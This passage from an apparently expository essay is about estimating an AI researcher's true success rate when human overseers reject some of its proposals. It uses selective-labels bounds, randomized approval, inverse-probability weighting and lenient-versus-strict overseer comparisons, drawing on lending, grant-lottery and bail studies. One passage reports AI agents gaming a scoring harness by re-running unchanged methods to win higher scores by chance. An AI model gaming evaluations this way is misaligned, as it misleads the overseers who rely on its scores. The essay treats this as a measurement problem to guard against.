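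Rankings can go wrong in the same way. A second AI researcher might also make 200 proposals, of which overseers approve 180 and 90 succeed. If rejections are ignored, it scores 50% and looks worse than the first, which scores 60%. But its bounds are 45% and 55%, which lie entirely inside the first one's range. If half of its 20 rejected proposals would have worked, its true success rate is 50%, slightly better than the first one's.

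### The same record with worse overseers

An obvious way to narrow the range is to assume that overseers are at least no worse than chance, so that rejected proposals would not have succeeded more often than approved ones. The upper bound then falls from 76% to 60%, and the two naive scores become the two ends of the range. Manski calls the price of such a step the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. (He also shows that data from several decision-makers can tighten the bounds if their cases are comparable.)

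The assumption can be false. Suppose 64 of the 80 rejected proposals would have worked instead of 24, perhaps because the overseers distrust unfamiliar methods and the AI researcher's best ideas use them. The lab's log would be the same, but the true success rate would be 136/200, or 68%.

| Rejected proposals that would have worked | True success rate | Error from ignoring rejections | Error from counting them as failures |
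|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 80 | 48% | 12 points too high | 12 points too low |
| 48 of 80 | 60% | None | 24 points too low |
| 64 of 80 | 68% | 8 points too low | 32 points too low |

The lab sees 120 approvals, 72 successes and 80 rejections with no recorded outcome in every row. Ignoring the rejections gives a success rate of 60%, which is too high for the AI researcher's proposals as a whole if overseers are good at spotting bad ideas, and too low if they tend to turn down good ones. The lab can't tell which way the 60% is wrong without knowing how good its overseers' rejections are.

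This makes arguments about the score hard to settle. A manager who trusts the overseers will say that 60% is too high, since they removed the weak proposals before anyone could test them, while a colleague who finds the overseers timid will say it is too low. Both are assuming they know whose judgement is better, which is often what people compute the score to find out.

### Choosing which disagreements to review

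A lab might ask who was right in some of its past disagreements instead of scoring all the proposals, but how it picks those disagreements can determine the answer.

Suppose that after each of the 80 rejections in the original example, the overseer used the free slot for a project of her own, and half of these replacements succeeded. Of the 24 rejected proposals that would have worked, 12 were displaced by a replacement that succeeded and 12 by one that failed. Suppose also that a reviewer knows exactly what every rejected proposal would have done. The reviewer compares each rejected proposal with its replacement and names the better one, tossing a coin when both would have succeeded or both would have failed.

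People are most likely to reopen an old decision when it went badly, so the lab might review only the 40 cases where the replacement failed. The AI researcher's proposal would have worked in 12 of them. In the other 28, both projects fail and the AI researcher wins 14 of the ties by coin toss, so it wins 26 of 40 comparisons, or 65%. If the lab had instead reviewed only the 40 cases where the replacement succeeded, the AI researcher could at best have tied. It would have tied in 12 cases and won 6 of those by coin toss, for a score of 15%.

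The AI researcher wins 32 of the 80 disagreements, or 40%. The overseer's choices were better overall: 50% of them succeeded, compared with 30% of the proposals they replaced. A lab that reviewed only the overseer's failures would have concluded that the AI researcher's proposals were better, even if its reviewer made no mistakes.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic's comparison of its models with its own researchers has a similar structure. It used 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour that led the work off course before it got back on track. The moments came from real sessions between January and March 2026, in which staff and Claude worked together on open-ended problems such as repeated crashes in a training run or a low benchmark score.

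The competing models had access only to the work from before the detour, but the judge, a separate Claude, had access to the session's outcome. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons in April 2026, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025. To estimate a practical ceiling, Anthropic had a model with access to the whole session write an ideal answer.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the human's decision had room for improvement, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers in general. Anthropic says the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison" and offers the human's choice as a fixed yardstick for comparing models over time. The test suits that purpose better, since every model faced the same moments and the selection favoured them all. With 129 moments, though, each percentage has a margin of error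 of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement from 51% to 64% is less certain than it looks.

Anthropic added the 127 strong human moves to check whether the judge was biased. The models won only about 20% of the time against these moves, which rules out a judge that nearly always sides with the AI, but not one with hindsight bias. The judge knew how the human's path had ended, but had to imagine where the model's suggestion would have led because nobody had followed it. A judge that marked down any step it knew had gone badly, and marked up any it knew had gone well, would also give the models a high win rate on the detours and a low one on the strong moves.

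Neither 64% nor 20% is a success rate over all disagreements, because Anthropic chose both sets of moments by how good the human's move was. The overall rate depends on how common each kind of moment is, which Anthropic doesn't report. Combining the two results would give about 24% if detours made up a tenth of all moments and strong moves the rest, and about 60% if detours made up nine tenths. Both estimates ignore moments when the human's move was neither a detour nor especially strong. They also treat the 20%, which Anthropic reports for its models in general, as if it were Mythos Preview's own score.

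The test also didn't select for disagreement, so a model may have proposed much the same step as the researcher at some of these moments. Comparing two similar steps reveals little about whose judgement is better. To estimate how often the model is right when it disagrees with the researcher, Anthropic would have to collect the model's advice before anyone knew how the session would go, keep the cases where the two disagreed, and follow that advice in a fair sample of them.

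## Running a random sample of the rejected proposals

A lab can learn how rejected proposals would have turned out by running some of them anyway. If people choose which ones to run, they will tend to pick ideas they like or those whose rejection someone still disputes, and the lab will learn little about the rest. Under randomized approval, the lab instead picks rejected proposals to run at random, giving each a known probability of selection.

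Random selection does not depend on how good a proposal is, so the selected proposals resemble the other rejected ones on average. This holds even for factors nobody recorded, such as whether an overseer remembered a similar attempt failing at her last job. No analysis of existing records can guarantee this resemblance.

### The procedure

1. Before the draw, the overseer marks each rejected proposal as safe or unsafe to run. A second person confirms the unsafe ones, which stay out of the draw.
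2. Someone other than the overseer picks from the safe ones with a random number generator and records each proposal's approval probability, meaning the chance that it runs.
3. The team runs each picked proposal as it would run an approved one, with the same computing time, the same quality of staff and the same number of attempts.
4. The people and AI agents who run and grade the work do not know that an overseer rejected it.
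5. The analyst weights each result by the inverse of its approval probability.

The draw should come soon after the rejection, while the team still uses the model that the proposal was meant to improve. The limit on attempts matters because a proposal that is tried enough times can succeed by luck. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 training methods that AI agents had submitted for scoring and caught cheating in 39 of them. In 26 of those, the agent had re-run an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

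Hiding the rejection is harder in a small team than in a bank, but the lab can put the sampled proposals into the same queue as approved ones and remove the field that shows the decision. An AI researcher that runs its own experiments may have the rejection in its notes, and it might work harder to prove the overseer wrong. A fresh copy without access to the decision log should run the experiments instead, much as Kanke had a separate agent implement each experiment in rTaste.

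### Why each success counts for five

In the running example, overseers approved 120 of 200 proposals, and 72 of those worked. They rejected the other 80, of which 24 would have worked. Suppose all 80 are safe and the lab picks 16 of them at random to run, so the approval probability is 0.2. Five of the 16 work.

An analyst who pools everything that ran gets 77/136, or 57%. That is hardly better than the 60% from ignoring rejections, because approved proposals make up 88% of the pool but only 60% of all proposals. Weighting corrects the imbalance. If $N$ is the number of proposals and $\pi_i$ is the approval probability of proposal $i$, the estimated success rate is

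$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \text{ run}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Approved proposals were certain to run, so they have $\pi_i = 1$ and each success counts once. Picked proposals have $\pi_i = 0.2$, so each success counts for five:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{72 + 5 \times 5}{200} = \frac{97}{200} = 48.5\%.$$

The true success rate is 48%. The method comes this close because each of the 24 rejected proposals that would have succeeded has a one-in-five chance of being sampled and counts as five successes if it is, so it adds one on average. Together, the 24 add 24 on average, however good or bad the overseers' judgement was.

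This method has a larger random error. One more success among the 16 would have raised the score to 51%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 46%. With these numbers, about 97% of possible draws would give a score between 41% and 56%. Running more of the rejected proposals reduces both the weights and the error.

| Rejected proposals run | Approval probability | Each success counts for | One success moves the score by | Margin of error (95%) |
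|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 points | 12 points either way |
| 16 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 points | 8 points either way |
| 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 point | 4 points either way |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 points | None |

Because the lab chose the 16 proposals at random, it can infer roughly how the other 64 would have done. If a manager had chosen the 16 by hand, their results would only have narrowed the worst-case bounds from 36–76% to 38.5–70.5%, since the other 64 could still all fail or all succeed.

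The same 16 results help show whether the overseers can spot bad proposals or are merely cautious. Rejected proposals worked 31% of the time, with a margin of about 21 percentage points either way, and approved ones worked 60% of the time, so the overseers were probably doing better than chance. Weighting also penalises an AI researcher for padding its list with hopeless ideas, because rejected ideas now count towards its score.

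A lab can give proposals different approval probabilities, for example by running close calls more often than long shots, as long as it weights each result by the inverse of its probability. But when a probability is very small, a single result can change the score a lot. A success that had a 2% chance of running would count as 50 successes and move the score by 25 points. Weighting can't account for proposals with zero probability, because they never run.

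### Loans for rejected applicants

A South African lender tried something close to this with real loans. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) describe working with the lender, which made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Its senior managers believed that branch staff were too strict, as a lab might suspect of its overseers.

Over two months in 2004, loan officers in eight branches approved about 1,700 first-time applicants and rejected 1,492. For the experiment, they also had to sort the rejected applicants into two groups. They judged 705 to be "egregious" risks, for reasons such as suspected fraud or a very bad credit history, and these had no chance of a loan. The other 787 were marginal. A computer program picked 325 of them at random, with probability 0.50 for those with better credit scores and 0.25 for the rest, and displayed a message to approve the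 loan. The applicants didn't know that chance was involved.

Management told the officers to follow the message every time, but only 172 of the 325 applicants (53%) got a loan. Branch staff had a financial reason to avoid risky loans, and the experiment did not change their pay.

Of those 172 borrowers, 71.5% had repaid in full by May 2005, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 borrowers whom officers had approved in the ordinary way. The officers' first judgement was probably right on average, but the difference was small. After staff costs, the company still made about $32 on each loan to a rejected applicant, against $45 on an ordinary one. Among borrowers with low credit scores, 75% of those whom officers had first rejected repaid, compared with 69% of those they had approved. That gap could easily be chance, because only 85 of the rejected applicants who got loans had low scores.

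The 71.5% repayment rate describes only a little over a quarter of all rejected applicants, those whom an officer would accept when pressed. Nobody lent to the 705, and officers refused 153 of the picked applicants a second time, presumably the ones they trusted least. Since the program picked at random, officers would probably have accepted a similar share of the marginal applicants it passed over. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (2009) reports that a lender in Manila also randomized only among marginal applicants.

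In the 2008 version of their paper, Karlan and Zinman defend the officers' discretion as realistic, because lenders usually loosen their standards by urging staff to take more risks while leaving the final decision to them. The design therefore suits a company that wants to know the effect of such encouragement. But a lab scoring an AI researcher needs to know about all the proposals, including those its overseers would reject again on a second look.

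Treating marginal rejections as typical usually makes the AI researcher look better than it is. Suppose overseers consider 40 of the 80 rejections close calls and the other 40 hopeless, and that 18 of the close calls and 6 of the "hopeless" proposals would work. Sampling only the close calls would suggest a success rate of about 45%. Applying that rate to all 80 gives 36 successes and a score of 108/200, or 54%, which is 6 points too high. The lab can avoid the error by keeping the "hopeless" proposals in the draw, even at a lower probability.

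Karlan and Zinman could get around the officers' refusals for outcomes they could observe whether or not someone got a loan. They had a survey firm interview the marginal applicants' households 6 to 12 months later, and compared everyone the program had picked with everyone it had not. Picked applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job. Being picked raised the chance of getting a loan by only about 50 percentage points, so the effect on those who got a loan because they were picked was roughly twice as large. This comparison can't recover the label of a blocked research proposal, because an experiment that never ran has no result. But a lab with many teams could use it to find out whether encouraging overseers to say yes more often speeds up a team's progress.

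### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders also use lotteries, though usually to choose fairly among good proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder, introduced one in 2017 for "Experiment!", a programme that gave up to €120,000 to risky ideas in science and engineering. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications in each round, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then drew the same number from a drum containing every application the jury considered eligible. In each group, 60% of grantees produced publications.

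The jury's favourites apparently did no better than the others, but the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023), a study of the programme carried out for the foundation, reports 117 awards under the new procedure, about half of them made by lot. With at most about 58 projects in each group, the true publication rates could differ by some 18 points. The lottery also included the jury's favourites, which made the two groups more alike. A project can also fail at what it set out to do and still produce a paper, so publication is a looser measure than a success criterion fixed in advance.

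The lottery provides no evidence about the proposals that the jury judged weak. The jury sorted applications into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable", and the last group never entered the draw, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) by DORA, an initiative to improve how institutions assess research. Most applications didn't reach the jury. The foundation received 2,748 over the four rounds with a lottery, and its staff can have shortlisted at most 480 of them.

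Other funders exclude weak proposals too. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60% of applicants pass its quality check and enter the draw. Funders have to justify each grant to donors or taxpayers, so they can hardly fund work that their own reviewers called unsound. A lab can more easily justify spending a week of computing time on an idea its overseer thinks hopeless.

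Averaging gains instead of counting successes could also give a lab an unstable estimate. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, found that citation counts varied more among the Austrian Science Fund's lottery projects than among its conventional grants, as one would expect from a programme designed for risky work. If rejected research ideas behave similarly, a few may produce very large gains, and one such gain among the 16 picked proposals would count five times.

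### Blocked proposals and half-hearted work

A lab's overseers may resist the random draw, as the loan officers did. Suppose they block six of the 16 proposals drawn, one of which would have worked. The lab runs the other ten, and four succeed. An analyst who treats those ten as a fair sample will estimate that 40% of rejected proposals would succeed. That implies 32 successes among the 80 rejected proposals and an overall score of 104/200, or 52%, instead of the 48.5% that running all 16 would have given.

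The score is too high because the overseers blocked mostly bad ideas. If they had blocked the most promising ones, perhaps to avoid embarrassment, it would have been too low. Counting all six as failures doesn't solve the problem either, since it gives 46%. Without knowing why the overseers objected, the analyst should treat the six outcomes as missing. Any number of the six might have worked, from none to all, so the score lies between 46% and 61% before allowing for sampling error.

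Preventing blocking is easier than correcting for it. Overseers should have to raise their objections before the draw, when they don't know which proposals will be picked. The lab should also not count the failures of picked proposals against the overseers' records or budgets, so that overseers don't face the same incentives as the loan officers.

Poor execution of the picked proposals lowers the score. If the team puts little effort into them and only three of the five that could have worked do so, the score falls to 87/200, or 43.5%. Each success lost this way lowers the score by 2.5 points, five times as much as one lost among approved proposals. The main protection is to hide the rejections from the team. Karlan and Zinman kept their experiment secret from the survey firm as well as from the applicants. One professor with a grant from "Experiment!" told Röbbecke and Simon that it would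 be nice to learn afterwards whether the jury or the lot had chosen the project. A lab can test its own secrecy by asking staff to guess which projects an overseer had rejected and checking whether they do much better than chance.

An overseer who knows that the lab will run a random fifth of her rejected proposals anyway may reject more freely. The weighted score remains correct on average, because it uses whatever decisions she made, but her approval rate may not be comparable with the previous year's.

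### Proposals too dangerous to run

Some proposals should never be included in the random sample, such as a proposal to test a hacking agent on other people's servers, or to train a model to evade its monitors without isolating it from the internet.

Suppose 20 of the 80 rejected proposals are too dangerous to run. The lab samples the other 60, again with probability 0.2, and runs 12. Four of them work, so the lab estimates 20 successes among the 60. If all 20 dangerous proposals would have failed, the score is 92/200, or 46%. If all 20 would have succeeded, it is 112/200, or 56%. This 10-point range would remain even if the lab ran all 60 safe proposals and so removed the sampling error.

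The lab could instead leave the dangerous proposals out of the calculation, which gives 92/180, or 51%. This is the success rate of the proposals that were safe to run. It is often the more useful figure, since few labs would credit an AI researcher for a dangerous experiment that met its criterion. But the lab should report the number of dangerous proposals next to it, because an AI researcher that keeps making them has poor judgement, even if its other ideas turn out well.

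Overseers could misuse the category to keep ideas they dislike out of the draw. The South African loan officers' "egregious" group made up 47% of all rejections and included people who merely had too much debt or were hard to contact, as well as suspected fraudsters. At that rate, a lab would exclude 38 of its 80 rejected proposals and be left with 19 points of uncertainty instead of 10. A second person should therefore confirm that each excluded proposal is unsafe. Proposals that are safe but too expensive to run in full leave the same kind of gap, although a cheap pilot may give some idea of their chances.

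### Running the human's direction and the AI's

If the random sample includes a proposal that an overseer replaced with her own project, the lab can compare the two directly. Chen and colleagues made a related comparison in August 2026, running human-chosen and AI-chosen research directions side by side.

The AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that remove faults such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from small language models. An agent proposes a method, trains a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and receives a score. It can repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The score reflects how far the method closes the gap between the original model's results and perfect results on several tests.

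In 30 runs, the agents started from an idea written by an experienced safety researcher. In another 30, on the same seven faults and models, they chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then build on it, but could switch to something else if that clearly worked better after a fair trial. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of human ideas given to each team in a test on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Seven teams of five agents got no human idea, seven got one idea to share, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea made the early search more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents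 converged on one family of techniques.

On these tasks, an overseer who replaced the agents' direction with a human one would have made no detectable difference on average. But the starting direction had little chance to matter, because each run's result was the best of many attempts and the agents were free to abandon the human idea. When Chen and colleagues tested the human ideas without letting anyone improve them, the ideas did worse than the agents' best methods on all seven faults. The agents' figure is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, but the contrast suggests that repeated improvement mattered more than the starting point. A lab that can do only one large training run can't use repeated attempts to recover from a bad starting direction.

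The study didn't involve overruling, either, because the 28 researchers wrote their own ideas instead of reviewing the agents' proposals. People who are no better than an AI researcher at inventing good directions may still be good at recognizing its bad ones. The researchers also had at most eight hours for each idea and averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that staff at leading labs might do better. They limit their conclusions to problems that existing tests can measure.

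A lab could adapt the design to real disagreements. It would record the AI researcher's proposal and let the overseer replace it if she objected. For a random sample of the replaced proposals, the lab would then run both the original project and its replacement from the same starting model with the same budget.

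## Comparing lenient and strict overseers

Running a random selection of rejected proposals takes computing time away from work that overseers prefer. A lab with several overseers may already have some of the missing outcomes, because some people approve more readily than others. If the lab assigns proposals to overseers at random, the ones a strict overseer rejects resemble work that a lenient colleague approved, and the lab knows how that work turned out.

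Suppose the lab in the running example had split its 200 proposals by lot between two overseers.

| | Proposals | Approved | Worked | Failed | Rejected, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict overseer | 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Lenient overseer | 100 | 80 | 42 | 38 | 20 |

The totals are still 120 approvals and 72 successes. But assigning the proposals by lot makes the two piles alike on average, so each should contain about the same number of proposals that would work. In the lenient overseer's pile, that number is at least 42, because 42 have already worked, and at most 62, because only 20 have no result. Apart from chance differences between the piles, the AI researcher's true success rate is therefore between 42% and 62%. If the lab ignored which overseer decided each proposal, it could only narrow the rate to between 36% and 76%.

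### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which uses the lenient decision-maker's cases to test whether an algorithm would make better decisions than a strict decision-maker. A lab could apply it as follows.

1. Take the 80 proposals that the lenient overseer approved, all of which have outcomes.
2. Rank them by the chance of success that the AI researcher gave each one before the decision.
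3. Remove the 40 with the lowest forecasts. That leaves 40 out of an original 100, the same approval rate as the strict overseer's.
4. Count how many of the remaining 40 worked, and compare that with the strict overseer's 30.

If 34 of them worked, using the AI researcher's forecasts to decide which proposals to cut would have been better than relying on the strict overseer. This comparison doesn't require guessing any missing outcomes, because the AI researcher chooses only among projects that ran.

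Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges using bail decisions in New York City, where judges working in the same courthouse at similar times see similar defendants. They sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Those additional detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. An algorithm choosing the same number of additional people to detain, from among those the most lenient group released, would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient group did.

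The stricter judges did worse because they detained people across the whole range of risk. The algorithm would have chosen all its additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the judges' additional detainees came from that group.

Contraction does not test the algorithm entirely on its own, because a lenient judge has already removed some cases. If the lenient judges were unusually good at noticing warning signs that were not in the data, the algorithm would get credit for their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on defendants whom the lenient group had released, then using it to predict missed court dates among those released by the stricter groups. The predictions were about right on average. They would have been too low if the lenient judges had been screening out hidden risks that the others missed.

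The study's best-known result is that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail 42.0% fewer people without increasing crime. (For New York, "crime" means missing a court date.) This result comes from a simulation rather than from contraction. In the simulation, the algorithm also releases people whom judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Even under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient group of judges would have missed court, the reduction in crime was 58.3% as large as in the main simulation.

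Contraction can only remove proposals from the lenient overseer's approved list, so it provides no evidence about the 20 she rejected. In the example, the AI researcher recommended all 200 proposals, which makes it more lenient than either overseer. Contraction can't show whether the AI researcher is right to be bolder than its overseers, and neither can a lab's ordinary records.

### Extending the trend to full approval

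To score all the recommendations, the lab needs to know what would happen at 100% approval. It can extrapolate from the two overseers' results, but the answer depends on which quantity it extrapolates.

| | 40% approved (strict) | 80% approved (lenient) | 100% approved (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 100 proposals | 30 | 42 | 48 |
| Success rate among approved proposals | 75% | 52.5% | 41% |

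Going from 40 approvals to 80 adds 12 successes, or three for every ten approvals. At that rate, the last 20 approvals would add six more, bringing the overall success rate to 48%, the true figure in this example. The success rate among approved proposals falls by 22.5 points between 40 and 80 approvals. Extending that decline in a straight line would lower it by another 11.25 points, to 41.25%.

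The second answer is impossible for the lenient overseer's pile, where 42 proposals out of 100 have already worked. The straight line goes wrong because an average falls slowly even when the newest cases are much worse than the earlier ones. To keep the average falling at a steady pace, each further proposal must be worse than the last by twice that amount. If $a$ is the share of proposals approved, the line for the success rate is $0.975 - 0.5625a$. Multiplying by $a$ gives the number of successes per proposal submitted, $0.975a - 0.5625a^2$, and the slope of that curve is the chance that the next proposal works:

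$$0.975 - 1.125a.$$

This chance is 7.5% at 80% approval and becomes negative at about 87%.

A straight line through the number of successes avoids this absurdity, but it assumes that the last 20 proposals are as good as the 40 on which the overseers' approval rates differ. If overseers approve the best ideas first, the last 20 should be worse than those 40, and the true rate would lie between 42% and 48%. If the lenient overseer turns down unusual ideas that would have worked, the true rate could be as high as 62%.

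The extrapolation also increases random error. The estimate of 48% equals one and a half times the lenient overseer's successes minus half of the strict overseer's, so one more success for the lenient overseer raises it by 1.5 points. With 100 proposals each, the margin of error is more than 10 points either way. Running 16 of the rejected proposals, chosen at random, would give a margin of about 8 points.

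### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) made the most detailed use of this method, and their study is close to the lab's question because it scores people who overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention. Judges rejected its advice in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

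A judge can override an algorithm without disagreeing about who is risky. She may simply want to release more people, or fewer, than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If judge $j$ released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Writing $M_j$ for the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and $M_{s(j)}$ for the same share under the algorithm, the score is

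$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}.$$

A positive score means that the judge's way of choosing led to more misconduct than the algorithm's.

The judge's misconduct rate is on record, but the algorithm's must be estimated because some of the defendants it rated low-risk were in jail. Angelova and colleagues took all defendants below a given risk score. For each of the 62 judges, they plotted the share of this group that the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They drew a line through the points and read off its value at 100% release. Assignment to judges was as good as random among people arrested at the same time and place, so that value estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, regardless of which judge heard each case. They repeated this for a range of risk scores to cover every judge's release rate.

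On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The comparison with random choice is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, against 15.9% of those whom judges released. That 1.2-point gap is only slightly larger than the estimate's standard error of 1.0 point. With 83% of defendants released, these figures imply that about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The share of judges doing worse than chance has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the share doing worse than the algorithm.

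Angelova and colleagues extrapolated the misconduct rate among released defendants, the method that gave an impossible answer in the worked example. It is much safer in their data. Judges who released more people did not have noticeably higher misconduct rates, and when a rate stays flat, extrapolating it gives the same result as extrapolating the count. Some judges also released over 95% of defendants, so the extrapolation did not have to go far. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst or best about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without using the differences between judges, the same kind of assumption could only place that share between 0% and 98%.

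Neither experience nor how often a judge overrode the algorithm predicted how well the judge did, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Stronger and weaker judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A research overseer who becomes wary of all data-cleaning projects after one expensive failure would be making the same kind of mistake.

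The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to score them on misconduct alone. A lab that copied the method would first have to leave out proposals that overseers rejected for cost or safety. It can keep those proposals when it estimates the AI researcher's own success rate, because that estimate only requires overseers to have different approval rates, whatever their reasons.

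### What two overseers establish without a trend line

Economists call the assignment of cases to decision-makers an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* works out when such an arrangement gives an exact answer. With two overseers and no other information about the proposals, its formula divides the difference in successes by the difference in approvals:

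$$\frac{0.42 - 0.30}{0.80 - 0.40} = 0.30.$$

The formula gives a success rate of 30% for the AI researcher, which the lenient overseer's 42 successes rule out. The 30% is a sensible figure for the proposals that only the lenient overseer would approve. It applies to all proposals only if the difference between the overseers' chances of approving a proposal is unrelated to how likely the proposal is to work. That condition fails here because the overseers agree on the best ideas and differ over mediocre ones. It may hold better among proposals with similar recorded features, but the paper describes its conditions for an exact answer as overly strong and derives bounds for when they fail.

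We can calculate the difference between the two overseers' total losses exactly without any such condition. As before, a failed project counts as a loss of one unit and a missed success as a loss of $c$ units. Per 100 proposals, the lenient overseer ran 28 more projects that failed and 12 more that succeeded than the strict one did. Since the piles are alike, the strict overseer must have missed 12 more successes, although nobody knows how many either of them missed in total. The lenient overseer's loss is therefore $28 - 12c$ units greater than the strict overseer's. Leniency is the better policy if missing a success is more than about 2.3 times as bad as running a failure.

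*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for any randomized trial of two systems in which people make the final decision. The proof relies on the earlier assumption that a case's outcome depends only on the decision in that case. D'Amour points out that applying the result takes only two familiar quantities, the difference in approval rates and the difference in failures. In the example these are 40 and 28, and $(1+c) \times 28 - c \times 40$ again equals $28 - 12c$.

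Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw an algorithm's risk assessment and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases. Interim results showed no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. A lab could run the same test by showing overseers the AI researcher's forecast for a random half of its proposals.

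A trial like this can also help score an AI that never makes a decision itself. Overruled proposals still leave a range, but a second group of human decisions can narrow it. With $Z$ for the overseer or system that handled a proposal, the range of possible cost differences between the AI alone and either human system has width

$$(1+c)\left[\Pr(A=1) - \max_z \Pr(A=1, D=1, Y=1 \mid Z=z) - \max_z \Pr(A=1, D=1, Y=0 \mid Z=z)\right].$$

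The two maximums come from the group with more known successes and the group with more known failures. In the running example, the lenient overseer has more of both, so the strict overseer's results do not narrow the range, and its width is $1 - 0.42 - 0.38 = 0.20$. But suppose the strict overseer were better at spotting good proposals and approved 50, of which 46 worked. The lab could then use her 46 successes and the lenient overseer's 38 failures, and the AI researcher's success rate would lie between 46% and 62% instead of 42% and 62%.

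An evaluator can't add the two overseers' successes together, because many of the proposals that worked under one resemble those that worked under the other, and nobody knows how many. One overseer's successes and the other's failures can't overlap, since no proposal both works and fails. D'Amour explains that this makes the combined range narrower than the one *The Selective Labels Problem* had suggested, which is based only on the most lenient decision-maker.

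The range was narrow enough to be useful in Dane County because the algorithm was stricter than the judge. In cases decided without the algorithm's advice, the judge released the defendant against its recommendation 20.7% of the time and demanded cash bail when the algorithm would not have only 9.4% of the time. If both kinds of error count equally, that 9.4% leaves a range about 19 points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the algorithm alone would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, and that it was significantly worse at classifying defendants by their risk of new violent crime. In the running example, overseers reject 40% of what the AI researcher recommends, so the same calculation gives a range of 80 points, or 40 points using the lenient overseer's pile.

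The Dane County judge did better than the algorithm, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. The algorithms, courts and measures differed, so neither result is much evidence of how good a lab's overseers are.

### Where the method fails in a laboratory

A lab is unlikely to have 62 overseers. A straight line always fits two points, so data from two overseers can't show whether the trend is curved. A third overseer with a different approval rate would provide a check, though a weak one if she read only 100 proposals. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and still found most individual scores too imprecise to rely on, so they report the share of judges who beat the algorithm instead of identifying which ones did.

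Labs also tend to send proposals to whoever knows the subject, which breaks the assumption that the piles are alike. Suppose ideas succeed more often in the lenient overseer's field, so that 47 of her 80 approved projects work, compared with 25 of the strict overseer's 40. The lab still has 72 successes from 120 approvals, but extrapolating the number of successes now gives 58%, which is 10 points too high. If the strict overseer had the easier field, with 35 successes to the lenient overseer's 37, the same method would give 38%.

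The remedy is to assign each proposal at random to an overseer qualified to judge it, and to compare overseers only within a field, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges who worked the same shifts. Unlike randomized approval, this doesn't require anyone to run a project that its overseer rejected, but it leaves fewer proposals in each comparison.

Overseers can affect a project after approving it. If each has the same computing budget, the lenient one must spread hers over twice as many projects, and some projects that would have worked with more resources will fail. Each success lost this way lowers the extrapolated score by 1.5 points. The lab should give every approved project the budget stated in its proposal.

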